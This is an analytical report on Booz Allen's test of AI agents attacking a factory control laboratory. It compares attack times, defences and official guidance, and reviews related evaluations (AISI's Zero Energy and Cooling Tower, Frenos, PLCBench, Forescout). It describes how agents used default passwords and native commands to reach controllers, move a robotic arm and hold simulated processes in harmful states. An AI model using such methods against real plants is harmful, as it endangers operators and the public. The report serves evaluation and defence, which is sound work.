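AISI also reports behaviour like that seen in the SCADA test, which makes Booz Allen's account of recovery easier to believe because AISI has nothing to sell. In AISI's test, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier networks. However, Zero Energy had no industrial equipment and nobody defending it, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

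In Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, almost three times as long as the run of 5 hours and 18 minutes in A News' headline. Astra may have spent much of the extra time on ideas that did not work. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came third in Booz Allen's September index, failed every Zero Energy run. Models released not long apart can evidently differ a great deal in their ability to keep going until something works, so it matters which two models Booz Allen used in October.

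The harness may have helped, since supporting software got weaker models past the point where they had been stuck in Booz Allen's September study. If the harness told the model to list other possible causes after every failure, that might be enough to make it look for a second version of the operator interface. The transcript of the SCADA run would show whether the model had the idea unprompted.

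## From network access to moving machinery, and how long it took

Most of what the agents did in Chantilly happened inside computers, but in the last test one of them moved a robotic arm. The agent found the arm and gained administrative control of it. According to InfoCom, it then worked out the arm's protection zones and motion limits and, after a person approved, moved the arm in a controlled way. Finding and moving the arm took a few minutes.

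### What the agent learned about the arm

An industrial arm has a motor at each joint and a controller that works out how far to turn it. Motion limits are settings that stop a joint from turning too far. Protection zones are areas the arm must avoid or slow down in because they contain a conveyor, a press or a person. Engineers choose both to suit the space around the arm when they install it, so the agent could not have learned them from a manual. It must have found them on the arm itself or elsewhere in the plant.

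It had a good reason to look, because a person is more likely to approve a movement that clearly won't hit anything, but an attacker planning a collision would want the same information.

No account suggests that the agent changed a safety limit or tried to. Administrative control might not have been enough to change one, because many arms keep their safety settings behind a separate password, and some require a person to confirm changes at the machine. The agent therefore showed that it could operate the arm within its safeguards, but not whether it could remove them, which matters more to anyone who works beside such a machine.

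### Why ordinary commands were enough

The arm is designed to move on command from anyone with the right password, so once the agent had control, it could move the arm without a new technique. The agents didn't need new techniques for most of the other plant equipment either, because they used native functions and default passwords. Help Net Security compares their methods to those of a skilled engineer.

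This makes the problem harder to fix than a software flaw, which the manufacturer could correct. The manufacturer can't remove the command that moves the arm, so it can only make the arm check more carefully who is sending it.

Using ordinary commands instead of new exploits also helps to explain the speed. A new exploit may need hours of trial and error, and a bad one can crash the device. An ordinary command usually works the first time if the address and values are right. An engineer might need ten minutes to look up one controller's default password and command set, and a plant may have dozens of different devices. A model that saw the manuals in training can skip much of that reading.

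The test did not uncover a new kind of attack. Years ago, engineers who knew industrial equipment could have done most of what the agents did, given enough time.

### What the 16 minutes cover

The figure of just over 16 minutes comes from a different scenario. It measures the time from the breach of the network's outer boundary until the agent acted inside the control zone, according to Help Net Security and InfoCom, or until it reached the industrial control network, according to Townsend. The difference may be small, since an agent that queries a controller for its identity has both reached the network and acted on it. None of the three sources describes the action, which could have been anything from reading a value to stopping a motor.

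A real attack would also include work before and after those 16 minutes. The attacker first has to find a way in, which can take weeks, or an afternoon if they buy a stolen password. After reaching the controllers, the attacker still has to learn enough about the industrial process to cause harm with them.

Some coverage merged this run with the robotic arm test. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, wrote that models had breached control networks and "manipulated physical OT equipment in just over 16 minutes". InfoCom places the arm in another test, and Eurasia Review calls it a separate scenario. Daws would still be right if the agent also moved equipment in the 16-minute run, but neither InfoCom nor Eurasia Review mentions this. Townsend's headline, that agents "move equipment in minutes", is accurate for the arm.

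Nobody has published a time for the whole route from the perimeter to a moving arm. One agent took 16 minutes to reach the controllers and another took a few minutes to move the arm, which adds up to roughly 20 minutes if the second run began where the first ended. The second agent probably started well inside the network, or with notes from earlier runs, because it is unlikely to have crossed the whole plant and taken over a robot so much faster than the first agent reached the controllers.

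The accounts also leave out whether the 16 minutes include waiting for human approval. If they do, five approvals of two minutes each would mean the agent worked for only about six minutes, rather than the full 16.

### How other attack times compare

The 16-minute figure is one result from one network, and attack times vary widely between networks. *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* (Medairy and Turner, 2026), an article in Booz Allen's magazine *Velocity*, reported that an automated attacker took full control of an office network in six minutes in research for Striker, the company's imitation AI attacker. The article also cited the security company ReliaQuest on how quickly real intruders move on from the first computer they enter. Help Net Security reported that AISI's runs on the hardened Zero Energy network took much longer.

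| Who measured it | What they timed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen, Striker research | Taking full control of an office network | 6 minutes |
| Booz Allen, October test | One run from the perimeter to the control zone | Just over 16 minutes |
| ReliaQuest | Real intruders moving beyond the first computer | 34 minutes (fastest: 4) |
| AISI | GPT-6.2 Astra gaining administrative control in Zero Energy | 15.4 hours (median) |
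| AISI | GPT-6 Astra doing the same | 42.6 hours (median) |

The two times for roughly the same goal, six minutes and 42.6 hours, differ by a factor of more than 400. The attackers differed, but the networks probably explain most of the gap. AISI encrypted or signed the traffic inside Zero Energy and gave administrators a dedicated workstation, so a model had to devise new techniques. In Chantilly, default passwords let the agents skip much of that work. The 16-minute result therefore depends on the state of the laboratory's network at least as much as on the agents' ability, and a plant with better passwords and stricter segmentation might take much longer to compromise.

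The ReliaQuest figures also make 16 minutes look less exceptional, because the fastest real intruders move between office computers in a quarter of that time. Crossing into a control zone should be harder, though.

AISI's figures also allow a rough estimate of what the Chantilly run might have cost. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, or about $11 an hour, and GPT-6 Astra cost about $10 an hour. At those rates, 16 minutes would cost about $3. Booz Allen's models and harness may have been far more expensive to run, but even at ten times the rate, the total would be about $30. Building the harness would cost much more.

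### Whether a defender could have stepped in

To keep an attacker out of the control zone, defenders have to detect the intrusion, decide what it is and what to do about it (which security teams call triage), and isolate the attacker. They succeed only if

detection time + triage time + isolation time < attack time.

Medairy and Turner report that in the Striker research, a traditional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert on a computer to the incident commander's approval of a response. This figure excludes the time before the alert and the time needed to carry out the response.

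Suppose the first alert comes three minutes after the breach and disconnecting the attacker takes two minutes. With 45 minutes of triage, the response takes 50 minutes, and the attacker spends the last 34 of them in the control zone. To disconnect the attacker before it gets there, the team would have to finish triage in under 11 minutes. This example combines a response time from an office network, an attack time from a factory laboratory and two invented numbers, so it only illustrates the calculation.

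Triage is the easiest term to shorten, because much of the 45 minutes is presumably spent finding the right people and getting their consent. Medairy and Turner propose that organisations agree on responses in advance. Software would quarantine a suspicious file automatically, one person would confirm before a login was cancelled, and people would still make the riskiest decisions but follow a script. If one person could confirm the isolation within five minutes, the total in the example would fall to ten minutes and the defenders would win.

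The article does not give the number of exercises behind the 45-minute figure, and a plant may well be slower to respond than an office. An analyst can disconnect a suspicious laptop without checking first, but Eurasia Review, citing US government guidance, notes that disconnecting a controller can itself be dangerous. Someone may first have to call an engineer who knows the process. Disconnecting the plant from the office network is usually safer, provided the plant can run without that connection.

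Detection may be the weakest part of the defence, and the speed of a team's response makes no difference if no alert comes. The SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, surveyed organisations with industrial systems in 2026. Only 18 percent were very confident that their OT security tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack, and another 55 percent were somewhat confident, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). InfoCom reports that the agents in Chantilly were harder to notice when they used native functions and connections that the equipment already trusted.

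However, the time the attacker takes to reach the control zone is the right deadline only if the defender wants to keep the attacker away from the controllers entirely. Reaching a controller does no damage in itself, so if the attacker needed another hour to work out how to cause harm, the 50-minute response would still come in time.

### From movement to damage

If a robot arm loads metal parts into a press, an attacker could try to wreck the press by ordering the arm to swing into it as it closes. The arm's motion limits may block the order. If the attacker changes those limits, steel blocks still restrict how far some joints can turn. The press may have its own sensor that keeps it open until the arm is clear. A fence keeps people away from both machines, and opening its gate cuts power to the arm. A worker who sees the arm behaving oddly can hit the emergency stop.

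An attacker might get past several of these safeguards and bend a gripper or ruin a tool. To destroy the press or injure someone, the attacker would have to know about all of them and find a way around each one, including some that have no network connection.

Plants that handle heat, pressure or chemicals add other protections. A spring-loaded valve opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, whatever the control software is doing. Many such plants also have a separate safety controller with its own sensors, which shuts the process down when a reading passes a fixed limit. Some owners connect this controller to the same network as everything else, to save money or to see its readings on the same screens, and this gives an intruder a way to reach it.

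The published descriptions of the Chantilly laboratory mention a protective relay but no separate safety controller, and nobody reports an attempt to push a process past its limits. According to InfoCom's summary of the study, Booz Allen cautioned that the consequences at a real site would depend on its architecture, equipment and mechanical safeguards, and on the attacker's access.

This qualification is fair, but the laboratory's arm stood in an isolated room with people supervising it, and some equipment in ordinary use is much less protected than a factory press. Yeni Şafak mentions a recent incident in France in which hackers manipulated supermarket refrigeration systems, spoiling food and starting fires.

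### Disruption without damage

An attacker who only wants to stop production needs much less. Safety systems protect people and equipment by stopping the process, so a plant can lose a day's output even when they work. The SANS report describes how this could happen in plants whose own AI software can send commands to the control system. An attacker who took over that connection could trigger an emergency shutdown by setting a temperature or pressure too high, or by changing it too quickly. An intruder who reached the same settings by another route could do the same.

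Stopping a machine is also easier than starting one, because engineers design equipment to start only when many conditions are met and to stop on any one of several signals. The blocked motor start and the short-lived refusal of a stop command in Chantilly fit this pattern, though two cases are weak evidence for it.

For the same reason, the SCADA test, in which an agent replaced the control room display with its own image, may have been more worrying than the arm test. Operators who can't see what a process is doing have to run it by hand or shut it down. Only 15 percent of respondents to a SANS survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026). An attacker who took over the screens would not need to understand the process or get past any mechanical stops.

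A factory can also lose money while every machine is running. Eurasia Review gives the example of a maker of precision parts that discovers an intruder in its control system. The machines are undamaged, but nobody can be sure that the recorded temperatures and settings are real. The maker may have to remeasure parts already boxed for shipment, and the customer may stop its own assembly line while it waits. The article presents this as a plausible consequence that Booz Allen did not test. The cost would depend largely on whether the factory kept measurements that the intruder could not have altered.

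## Which defences slowed the agents and what operators are advised to do

The defences in Booz Allen's laboratory slowed the agents but did not keep them from any of the eight objectives. Help Net Security reports that firewalls, segmentation and security software slowed or flagged the agents, and InfoCom adds that they blocked some actions. An agent can still reach a machine after a firewall blocks one connection if it finds another.

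Nobody has published how long each defence held. In one run, the agent crossed from the perimeter to the control zone in just over 16 minutes, so all the barriers in between delayed it by less than that in total. They may have delayed the agents for much longer in other runs. Booz Allen could measure a defence's effect by repeating the same run several times with that defence switched off.

The local setting that blocked a remote motor start was the clearest defensive success in the test, since no account describes a way around it. The controller also briefly rejected a stop command, but the reason is unclear. It may check who is allowed to stop the machine, which other plants could copy, or the agent may have made a mistake in the command, in which case the rejection was not a defence.

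### Why the agents became harder to see

Ordinary security tools have little evidence with which to detect an intruder who uses native functions and trusted connections, as the agents did. Security software on a computer looks mainly for malicious programs and for ordinary programs that behave strangely. A firewall checks a message's source, destination and type. If an agent sends a stop command through the SCADA gateway, there is no malicious program to find, and the firewall receives a normal message from its usual server. The controller usually can't run its own security software.

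Human intruders also do this, and security specialists call it "living off the land". Capra and colleagues write that signature-based detection, which compares files and traffic with those of known attacks, fails against this approach by design.

The agents were probably easier to spot earlier, while they were exploring the network. An agent without a map of the network has to contact many addresses to find out what is there, and traffic in a plant is much more regular than in an office. A gateway may request the same reading from the same motor drive every second for years. A computer that contacts forty devices for the first time stands out, but only if somebody is monitoring the plant's network as well as the office's. After an agent takes over the gateway, most of this contrast disappears.

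### Barriers between the office and the plant

Segmentation limits how far an intruder can get from the first computer they compromise. It takes a lot of work, because engineers have to learn which connections the plant needs before they block the rest. A wrong rule can cut off a controller during production. Segmentation is weakest where the plant needs a connection to stay open. The SCADA gateway in Chantilly already reached both process cells, so a firewall between the cells would have made little difference to an attacker who controlled the gateway.

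A plant can reduce this weakness by limiting what the gateway may do. The gateway could read values from all 14 devices but change them only on the few that operators adjust from their screens. Or each cell could have its own gateway, so an attacker who took over one would reach only half the plant, but the owner would have to buy and maintain two.

Booz Allen also advises owners to restrict remote access for equipment makers and contractors. These connections are often poorly documented and rarely reviewed, according to an article on FedScoop. Many run through a VPN, an encrypted link that makes a distant computer part of the plant's network. According to the article, a VPN can grant too much trust once a session is open. An intruder with a contractor's password may then be able to reach machines that the contractor never services.

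Under a stricter arrangement, the plant's staff open the connection for one job on one machine and close it afterwards. The drawback is that if a production line fails at three in the morning, the manufacturer's engineer can't log in until somebody on site agrees. Hammer notes in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* that remote access also lets a crew of two run a plant that used to need six. An attacker who already controls the contractor's laptop can still get in by waiting until the staff open the connection.

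One-way gateways are the strictest barrier of this kind. They let data out of the plant but not in, often by using a light source on the plant side and a light sensor on the office side. Managers can still see production figures, but no software in the office can send a command back over that link. InfoCom does not list one-way gateways among Booz Allen's recommendations. If such a gateway had been the only link between office and plant in Chantilly, the agent in the 16-minute run could not have crossed it from the office side.

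Few plants can rely on a one-way gateway alone, because they still need to bring in software updates and new production settings. Staff often carry these in on USB sticks. Capra and colleagues report that Booz Allen traced 60 percent of the cyber incidents of unknown origin at one global manufacturer to USB devices that insiders had brought in. A one-way gateway also prevents remote repair, so some owners add a separate connection for the equipment manufacturer, which an attacker can also use.

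### Passwords and switches

Of the steps on Booz Allen's list, replacing default passwords probably gives the most protection for the effort, given how much the agents relied on them. If each device has its own password, an intruder who steals one cannot use it on every device. Many owners have not taken this step. Hammer cites a May 2024 report by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which found that over 70 percent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic federal cybersecurity requirements. The EPA's examples included unchanged default passwords, a single login for the whole staff, and former employees who still had access.

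A plant with 300 devices needs 300 passwords, though, and somebody has to keep the list where operators can reach it in an emergency but intruders can't. Some old devices have a password that the owner cannot change.

Passwords also protect only the functions that require a login. They can keep an agent from gaining administrator access to a device, but if a plant's controllers don't check who is sending a command, an agent could still stop a machine even after the owner had replaced every password.

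A physical local-control switch works even against unverified commands, because nobody can turn it remotely. The accounts of the motor episode mention a local setting, which may have been a switch on the equipment or a value in its software. The difference matters to an owner who wants to copy it, because an attacker with administrative control might be able to change the software value. Many PLCs also have a key switch on the front that blocks changes to the stored program. It does not block ordinary commands, which the process needs to run. Engineers also often leave it in the position that allows changes, so that they don't have to walk to the controller each time.

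The main drawback of all such switches is that someone has to walk to them. A large press that starts once a shift, with a worker beside it, can easily stay on local control, but a pump that has to switch on and off forty times a night at an unstaffed station can't. The switch may also have no effect on a machine that is already running under remote control, as most machines are for most of the day.

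### Watching the controllers

The agents were harder to detect when they behaved like normal equipment, so Booz Allen recommends monitoring changes to controllers and industrial functions. A monitoring system can compare the program in each PLC with an approved copy and raise an alarm if they differ. Capra and colleagues recommend that it also look for commands outside the usual limits and for changes to a device's built-in software outside planned maintenance. They advise owners to find devices by monitoring existing network traffic, because an old controller may crash when a security tool sends it unexpected requests.

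Monitoring by itself does not stop an attack, and it can overwhelm staff with false alarms. If a plant's network carries a million messages a day and the monitoring system wrongly flags one in 100,000, staff get ten false alarms a day. With 3,650 false alarms a year and perhaps one real intrusion, they will soon stop checking carefully.

Changes to a controller's program are much rarer than ordinary commands. If engineers make five a month, someone can check each one against a work order. That makes program changes worth monitoring, but monitoring them won't catch an agent that only sends ordinary commands. Checking whether commands are within their usual limits will catch an agent that orders a motor to run at twice its normal speed, but will probably miss one that stops the motor when an operator might have.

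Some owners will use AI to sort the alarms. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, written with help from the NSA's AI Security Center and the FBI, applies to such systems. It warns that AI models of an industrial process can drift over time. As pumps wear and filters clog, normal readings may change, and a model that nobody has updated will raise more false alarms or miss real ones.

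Booz Allen wants to let trusted AI agents take some defensive actions by themselves, such as installing security updates on systems that face the internet. That is reasonable for a web server, but an automatic update to a controller could stop production. In their article on operational technology, Capra and colleagues ask owners to try every automated response in a testbed first. Trust is another obstacle, as only 28 percent of the federal officials in Booz Allen's 2026 survey were confident that AI agents could be deployed securely.

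### Backups and restoration drills

Booz Allen also recommends keeping tested backups of controller logic, settings and operator applications, and practising restoring them to a trustworthy state. Backups shorten the time a plant stays down but don't prevent intrusions. They work equally well whether the outage was caused by an AI agent, a criminal gang or an employee's mistake.

An untested backup often turns out to be useless. Engineers may have changed a program at the machine and forgotten to save the new version, or the only laptop with the right software may have belonged to someone who has retired. Rebuilding one PLC from its backup as a drill lets a plant find such problems before an emergency. The main drawback is that the drill requires spare equipment or a planned stop.

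An intruder who has been in the plant for months may have altered the backups as well. Owners can keep older copies offline, but they need to know when the intruder arrived to choose a copy from before that date. The monitoring records are the best place to find out, provided the intruder could not change those too. Backups can't repair physical damage such as a bent shaft, so if an attack damages a machine, the plant has to wait for parts.

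Owners with limited money should probably start with passwords, a review of remote connections, and one restoration drill, none of which requires new controllers. Passwords and the review would have removed some of the shortcuts that the Chantilly agents used, and the drill helps with recovery even if every defence fails.

### Zero trust and the official guidance

A zero trust system checks every request and gives no user or device access merely because of its place on the network. Each request gets only the access the task needs, and the designers assume that an intruder is already inside. Most of the measures above can form part of zero trust. In an office, this usually means that employees must prove who they are, on a device the company recognises, each time they open something sensitive.

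In a plant, most requests come from machines. Under zero trust, a PLC might accept a new program only from one engineering workstation, and only while an identified engineer is logged in. Zero trust would have made the SCADA gateway in Chantilly less useful to an attacker by limiting what it was permitted to do. But whoever controlled the gateway could still have started and stopped machines, because operators need to do that from their screens.

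Several governments had given similar advice before the October test. The most detailed document is *Zero Trust for Operational Technology Activities and Outcomes*, which the US Department of War (the Pentagon) published for its own systems in November 2025. It defines 105 activities, 84 for a basic target level and 21 for an advanced one, according to Capra and colleagues. It covers process controllers separately from the systems that supervise them. Owners can adapt the list to their equipment, and the department does not expect most of them to carry out all 105 activities.

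| Guidance | Date | Written for | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zero Trust for Operational Technology Activities and Outcomes* (Department of War) | November 2025 | Military systems | Department policy, which owners can adapt |
| *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, Australian Signals Directorate and partners) | December 2025 | Plants that install AI themselves | Advice |
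| *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology* (CISA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partners) | January 2026 | Operators of essential services | Advice, with no deadline |
| *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (CISA and partners) | April 2026 | OT owners | Advice |

The April guide is the closest to Booz Allen's recommendations. According to Capra and colleagues, it advises owners to know what equipment they have, divide their networks, check identities strictly and monitor continuously. It gives more weight than Booz Allen does to supply-chain risk, meaning that a device or update may arrive already compromised. As far as anyone has reported, the October test did not cover that risk, and strict passwords would do little to reduce it.

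The January principles add planning for isolation, in which the owner works out how to disconnect all or part of the plant and what will still run afterwards. Having this plan ready would shorten triage during an attack.

The December AI principles cover AI that owners choose to install, not intruders like the Chantilly agents. But an owner who has followed the rest of the advice could reopen a route into the control zone by connecting that AI carelessly.

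Very little in these documents or in Booz Allen's advice on the October test is specific to AI attackers. The agents worked much as a skilled engineer would, so the defences against skilled engineers are still the right ones. The argument for acting sooner is that many more people may soon be able to attack this way.

### The problem of old equipment

Much of this advice assumes equipment that can check an identity, which many old devices can't. In an online survey that Booz Allen (2026) ran with the research firm Market Connections in April, 56 percent of respondents named old systems that can't support modern security controls as one of the two biggest barriers to zero trust in OT. The full results were:

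| Barrier | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| Old systems that can't support modern controls | 56% |
| Responsibility split between IT, OT and outside operators | 44% |
| Too few staff who know both OT and cybersecurity | 37% |
| Deadlines or rules that don't match technical or operational realities | 29% |
| Uptime requirements that limit changes | 19% |
| Poor knowledge of equipment and its connections | 15% |

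The respondents were just over 100 federal decision-makers and people who influence decisions, all involved with IT and cybersecurity. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points, so the order of the top two answers is uncertain. Plant engineers might have answered differently. Only 19 percent of respondents named uptime, which engineers usually mention first when someone proposes changing a running process. That figure may be low partly because respondents could give only two answers.

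Owners can solve part of the problem by putting the check in front of the old device. A small firewall beside a twenty-year-old PLC can block everything except commands from the gateway, and the PLC doesn't have to change. This is an improvement, but the PLC still acts on any message that gets past the firewall, including one from a gateway that an attacker controls. The firewall is also another device that can fail and stop the machine.

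Owners also don't have to treat every device alike. They can list the ones that can't check identities and start with those that could hurt somebody or stop the whole plant. Capra and colleagues describe a large industrial company that found blind spots across thousands of devices, then divided its critical networks and protected its computers without disrupting production. They do not name the company or say how much the work reduced risk, and Booz Allen sells this kind of work, so the example shows at most that such a programme is possible.

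Owners can also buy better equipment when the old machines wear out. Capra and colleagues point to a projected $5 trillion of industrial modernisation and construction in the United States, where builders could include security from the start at far lower cost than adding it later. This will help new plants more than existing ones. If devices last 25 years and an owner replaces them at a steady rate, only a fifth will be new after five years, and a single old controller on the network may be enough for an attacker to stop a production line.

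The objection is therefore a strong argument against full zero trust in an old plant, but not against most of the simpler measures. A 1998 controller can't verify a digital certificate, but its owner can still put it behind a firewall, keep a copy of its program in a safe and turn its key to the locked position.

### Binding deadlines

In its September study, a month before it published the factory test, Booz Allen proposed that the US government set enforceable deadlines for critical infrastructure. CISA and the agencies responsible for each sector would set minimum standards and dates for meeting them and fixing any weaknesses. Operators would have to show, in regular exercises against current AI and with independent checks, that they could contain an intrusion and keep essential services running. The company wants executives held accountable for the results.

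Its main argument is that owners may act too late. In September, only one of the 18 models Booz Allen tested could carry out a complete intrusion by itself, but the firm expected most of them to be able to do so within six months. The January principles have no deadline, and owners often postpone expensive changes when they can. Customers and neighbours bear much of the harm when a water or power company fails, so the company's own losses may not lead it to spend as much as the public would want.

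In Booz Allen's own survey, 29 percent of respondents complained of deadlines or rules that don't match reality. A refinery, for example, may shut down for major maintenance only once every few years. If the deadline for fixing a flaw falls between two shutdowns, the owner must either stop production to fix it or change equipment while it is running, which can be more dangerous than the flaw.

Small operators would find it hardest to comply. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and Hammer notes that most are small and have no IT department. Without public money, they would have to raise water bills to pay for consultants. Rules can also lead operators to focus on whatever the inspector checks. Booz Allen recognises this danger and asks for demonstrated resilience, not just "compliance on paper".

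Agencies may also lack the power to impose such rules. In March 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems. Three states sued, two water-industry associations joined them, and a court put the policy on hold. The EPA withdrew it that October. Capra and colleagues argue that CISA needs clearer authority to set basic requirements for high-risk sectors, so the company's plan may depend on Congress.

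Binding rules work in some places. According to Hammer, federal regulations already require gas pipeline operators to have a rehearsed fallback to manual operation. Such a rule specifies the required result but lets operators choose the equipment, so it doesn't go out of date with each new AI model.

Deadlines make the most sense for steps that need no new equipment, such as replacing default passwords, listing every remote connection and restoring a controller from its backup. A regulator could reasonably give owners a year for these. Tying the replacement of old controllers to each plant's next major shutdown would be safer than setting one date for a whole sector.

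The exercises against AI attackers are the hardest part of the proposal to carry out. It would be unsafe to run an attacking agent on a working chemical plant, so operators would need a testbed that resembles their own site. A large utility could build one, but a town with two water operators would have to share one.

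## What other experiments with AI on industrial systems found

Other groups tested AI models in 2026 on some of the steps that Booz Allen's agents took in Chantilly. Two security companies, Frenos and Forescout, studied how well models can plan an attack on a plant and adapt an attack to a new device. Researchers at three universities gave agents access to real controllers to see whether the agents could do lasting harm to a simulated process. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models on simulated networks, one of which leads to an industrial control system. None of these experiments repeats the Chantilly test, but most have published figures that Booz Allen left out, such as the number of attempts.

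### Planning an attack from supplied information

Frenos released its study in October 2026, the same month as Booz Allen. According to Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, Frenos tested six frontier models and four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It described to each model the target, the attacker's existing access, the available actions and the goal. The model had to link the actions into a plan, which the researchers then simulated to check whether it would have reached the goal.

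According to Yeni Şafak, the study's 16,980 tests consisted of 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs. On the complete plans, three frontier models succeeded in 92.9, 91.9 and 89.5 percent of attempts, and the other three in 31.9, 18.8 and 17.9 percent. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2 percent, and the best American one in 5.2 percent.

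The models averaged about 250 attempts each, so the differences among the top three could easily be chance, but the drop from 90 to 32 percent is too large for that. The press accounts do not explain the drop. The weaker models may have reasoned badly or refused some of the tasks. Frenos withheld the models' names, so outsiders cannot check which explanation is right.

The drop also makes it harder to interpret Booz Allen's description of its two models as advanced ones from leading providers. That description could fit any of Frenos's six frontier models, half of which failed most of the planning tasks.

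Frenos distinguished coverage (the share of attack routes on which a model succeeded at least once) from consistency (the share of all attempts that succeeded). Booz Allen's result of eight out of eight measures only coverage.

The Frenos test gave the models a list of possible actions and a description of the target, which the Chantilly agents had to work out for themselves. Even with this help, not every plan was complete. The results suggest that the best models can usually plan an attack once somebody has done the reconnaissance, and Booz Allen's test suggests that some models can do the reconnaissance too.

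Open-weight models scored low, but they are catching up with closed ones. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. In 2025, AISI had estimated the lag at six to ten months. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models to match the cyber ability of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generation during 2027.

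### Getting stuck in the office network

AISI's simulated network "Cooling Tower" requires the attacker to break into systems, which Frenos's models never had to do. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to get through ordinary IT systems before reaching an industrial control system. The Decoder describes it as a seven-step attack.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower. The model got stuck in the IT sections, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, so the failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed on the IT steps, The Decoder reported. A newer version of Mythos Preview then became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's May post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

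The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The post doesn't specify where the other seven attempts failed, so it's unclear whether the industrial part had become the obstacle.

Five months before Booz Allen published, a model in AISI's Cooling Tower test got from an office network to an industrial control system, which partly supports Booz Allen's result. But the model failed in most of its attempts, even though the network was small and undefended and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alerts. The models Booz Allen tested may have been better, or its factory network may have been easier to attack.

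### Holding a process in a dangerous state

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) began their *PLCBench* test at the controller. They connected four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers to simulations of tanks and heaters. The PLCs ran their control programs and reacted to the simulated readings, so an agent had to work against a controller programmed to keep the process normal.

The agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and a limited view of the readings. It had to find out how to communicate with the controller and which of its stored values affected the process. To succeed, it had to keep the process in the harmful state for 30 consecutive seconds, within a limit of 100 actions and one hour. The researchers took the result from the simulation's records and ignored what the agent claimed.

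Five models made 48 attempts each, and 75 of the 240 attempts (31 percent) succeeded. GPT-5.5 had the most successes with 38, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 15, Kimi K2.7 with nine, Claude Sonnet 5 with eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro with five.

The researchers paired every controller with every process and let each model try each pairing three times. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once on all 16 pairings, but all three times on only nine of them. In a summary as brief as Booz Allen's, its coverage score would look perfect, and readers couldn't tell how often it had failed.

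The researchers also recorded how far each run got:

| Stage | Runs that reached it (of 240) |
|---|---|
| Found the service through which the controller communicates | 191 |
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed any value | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process depends on | 137 |
| Kept the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

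Of the 165 failed runs, 98 failed before the agent could read anything from the controller, 62 failed after it had changed a value that mattered, and five failed in between. Once an agent could communicate with a controller, it nearly always found something relevant to change.

Some PLCs were much harder to communicate with than others. Nearly every run got valid data from two of them, but only 12 of 60 did so from each of the other two, and all of those runs used GPT-5.5 or Gemini. The researchers can't tell whether the protocol, the device or the available software caused the trouble, because each protocol appeared on only one PLC. Booz Allen's result may therefore have depended heavily on the choice of equipment. The Chantilly laboratory had devices from several manufacturers, but nobody has published how the agents did on each.

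The later failures came from the process itself. In the heating task, the agent had to keep the temperature above a harmful level but below the slightly higher point where automatic cooling began. In the hardest task, four connected tanks affected one another, and the agent had to overfill one while keeping another about half full. Of the 33 runs that changed a relevant value in that task, 11 succeeded.

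This is a harder kind of objective than any on the known Chantilly list, where the most physical task was to move an arm within its limits. GPT-5.5 caused lasting harm in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value, despite the controller's corrective action. However, the harm occurred in a simplified simulation, which has safety devices such as relief valves only if someone programs them.

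Agents also did better when they could see more of the process. In a separate comparison, the share of runs that succeeded after a relevant change rose from 44 to 64 percent with fuller readings. Zhou and colleagues present this as an association, but a causal link is plausible because an agent that can see the effect of a change can correct it. The result suggests that plant owners, who usually worry most about who can send commands, should also restrict who can read live process data, because an intruder can use it to adjust an attack. The SCADA gateway in Chantilly would have let an attacker send commands and read live data.

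The agents' standing instructions did advise them to make small changes, check the results and treat a failure as information for the next attempt. This advice is close to the recovery behaviour that Booz Allen described in Chantilly, so part of such behaviour may come from the harness. Zhou and colleagues published the instructions, so readers can judge how much they helped.

GPT-5.5 failed to get through the IT part of Cooling Tower. In a different test with a different harness, it started with a direct connection to a controller and succeeded in 79 percent of runs. Together, the results suggest that the office network was a better obstacle to the model than the controllers were. If so, the barriers between office and plant provided much of the plant's protection.

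### Adapting an exploit to another controller

The PLCBench agents, like most of those in Chantilly, sent controllers the kind of commands they accept in normal operation. In September 2026, Forescout's researchers studied attacks that instead exploit a software flaw to run the attacker's own code on the controller. Forescout notes that this can give an attacker routes and a degree of control that ordinary commands may not.

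The researchers already had an exploit that worked on one PLC and used AI to adapt it to a similar model. They first tried Claude Sonnet 4.6, which crashed the second controller but could not get code to run on it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They then switched to Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded. The work took eight hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in model use, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*.

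The researchers not only approved steps but also steered the model away from false leads and dead ends throughout, so the experiment measured what experts can do with a model's help. Someone without their knowledge might have spent the same $535.74 and achieved nothing. In Chantilly, by contrast, the published failures suggest that people let the agents make mistakes. The two results are compatible because logging in with a default password takes much less skill than adapting an exploit.

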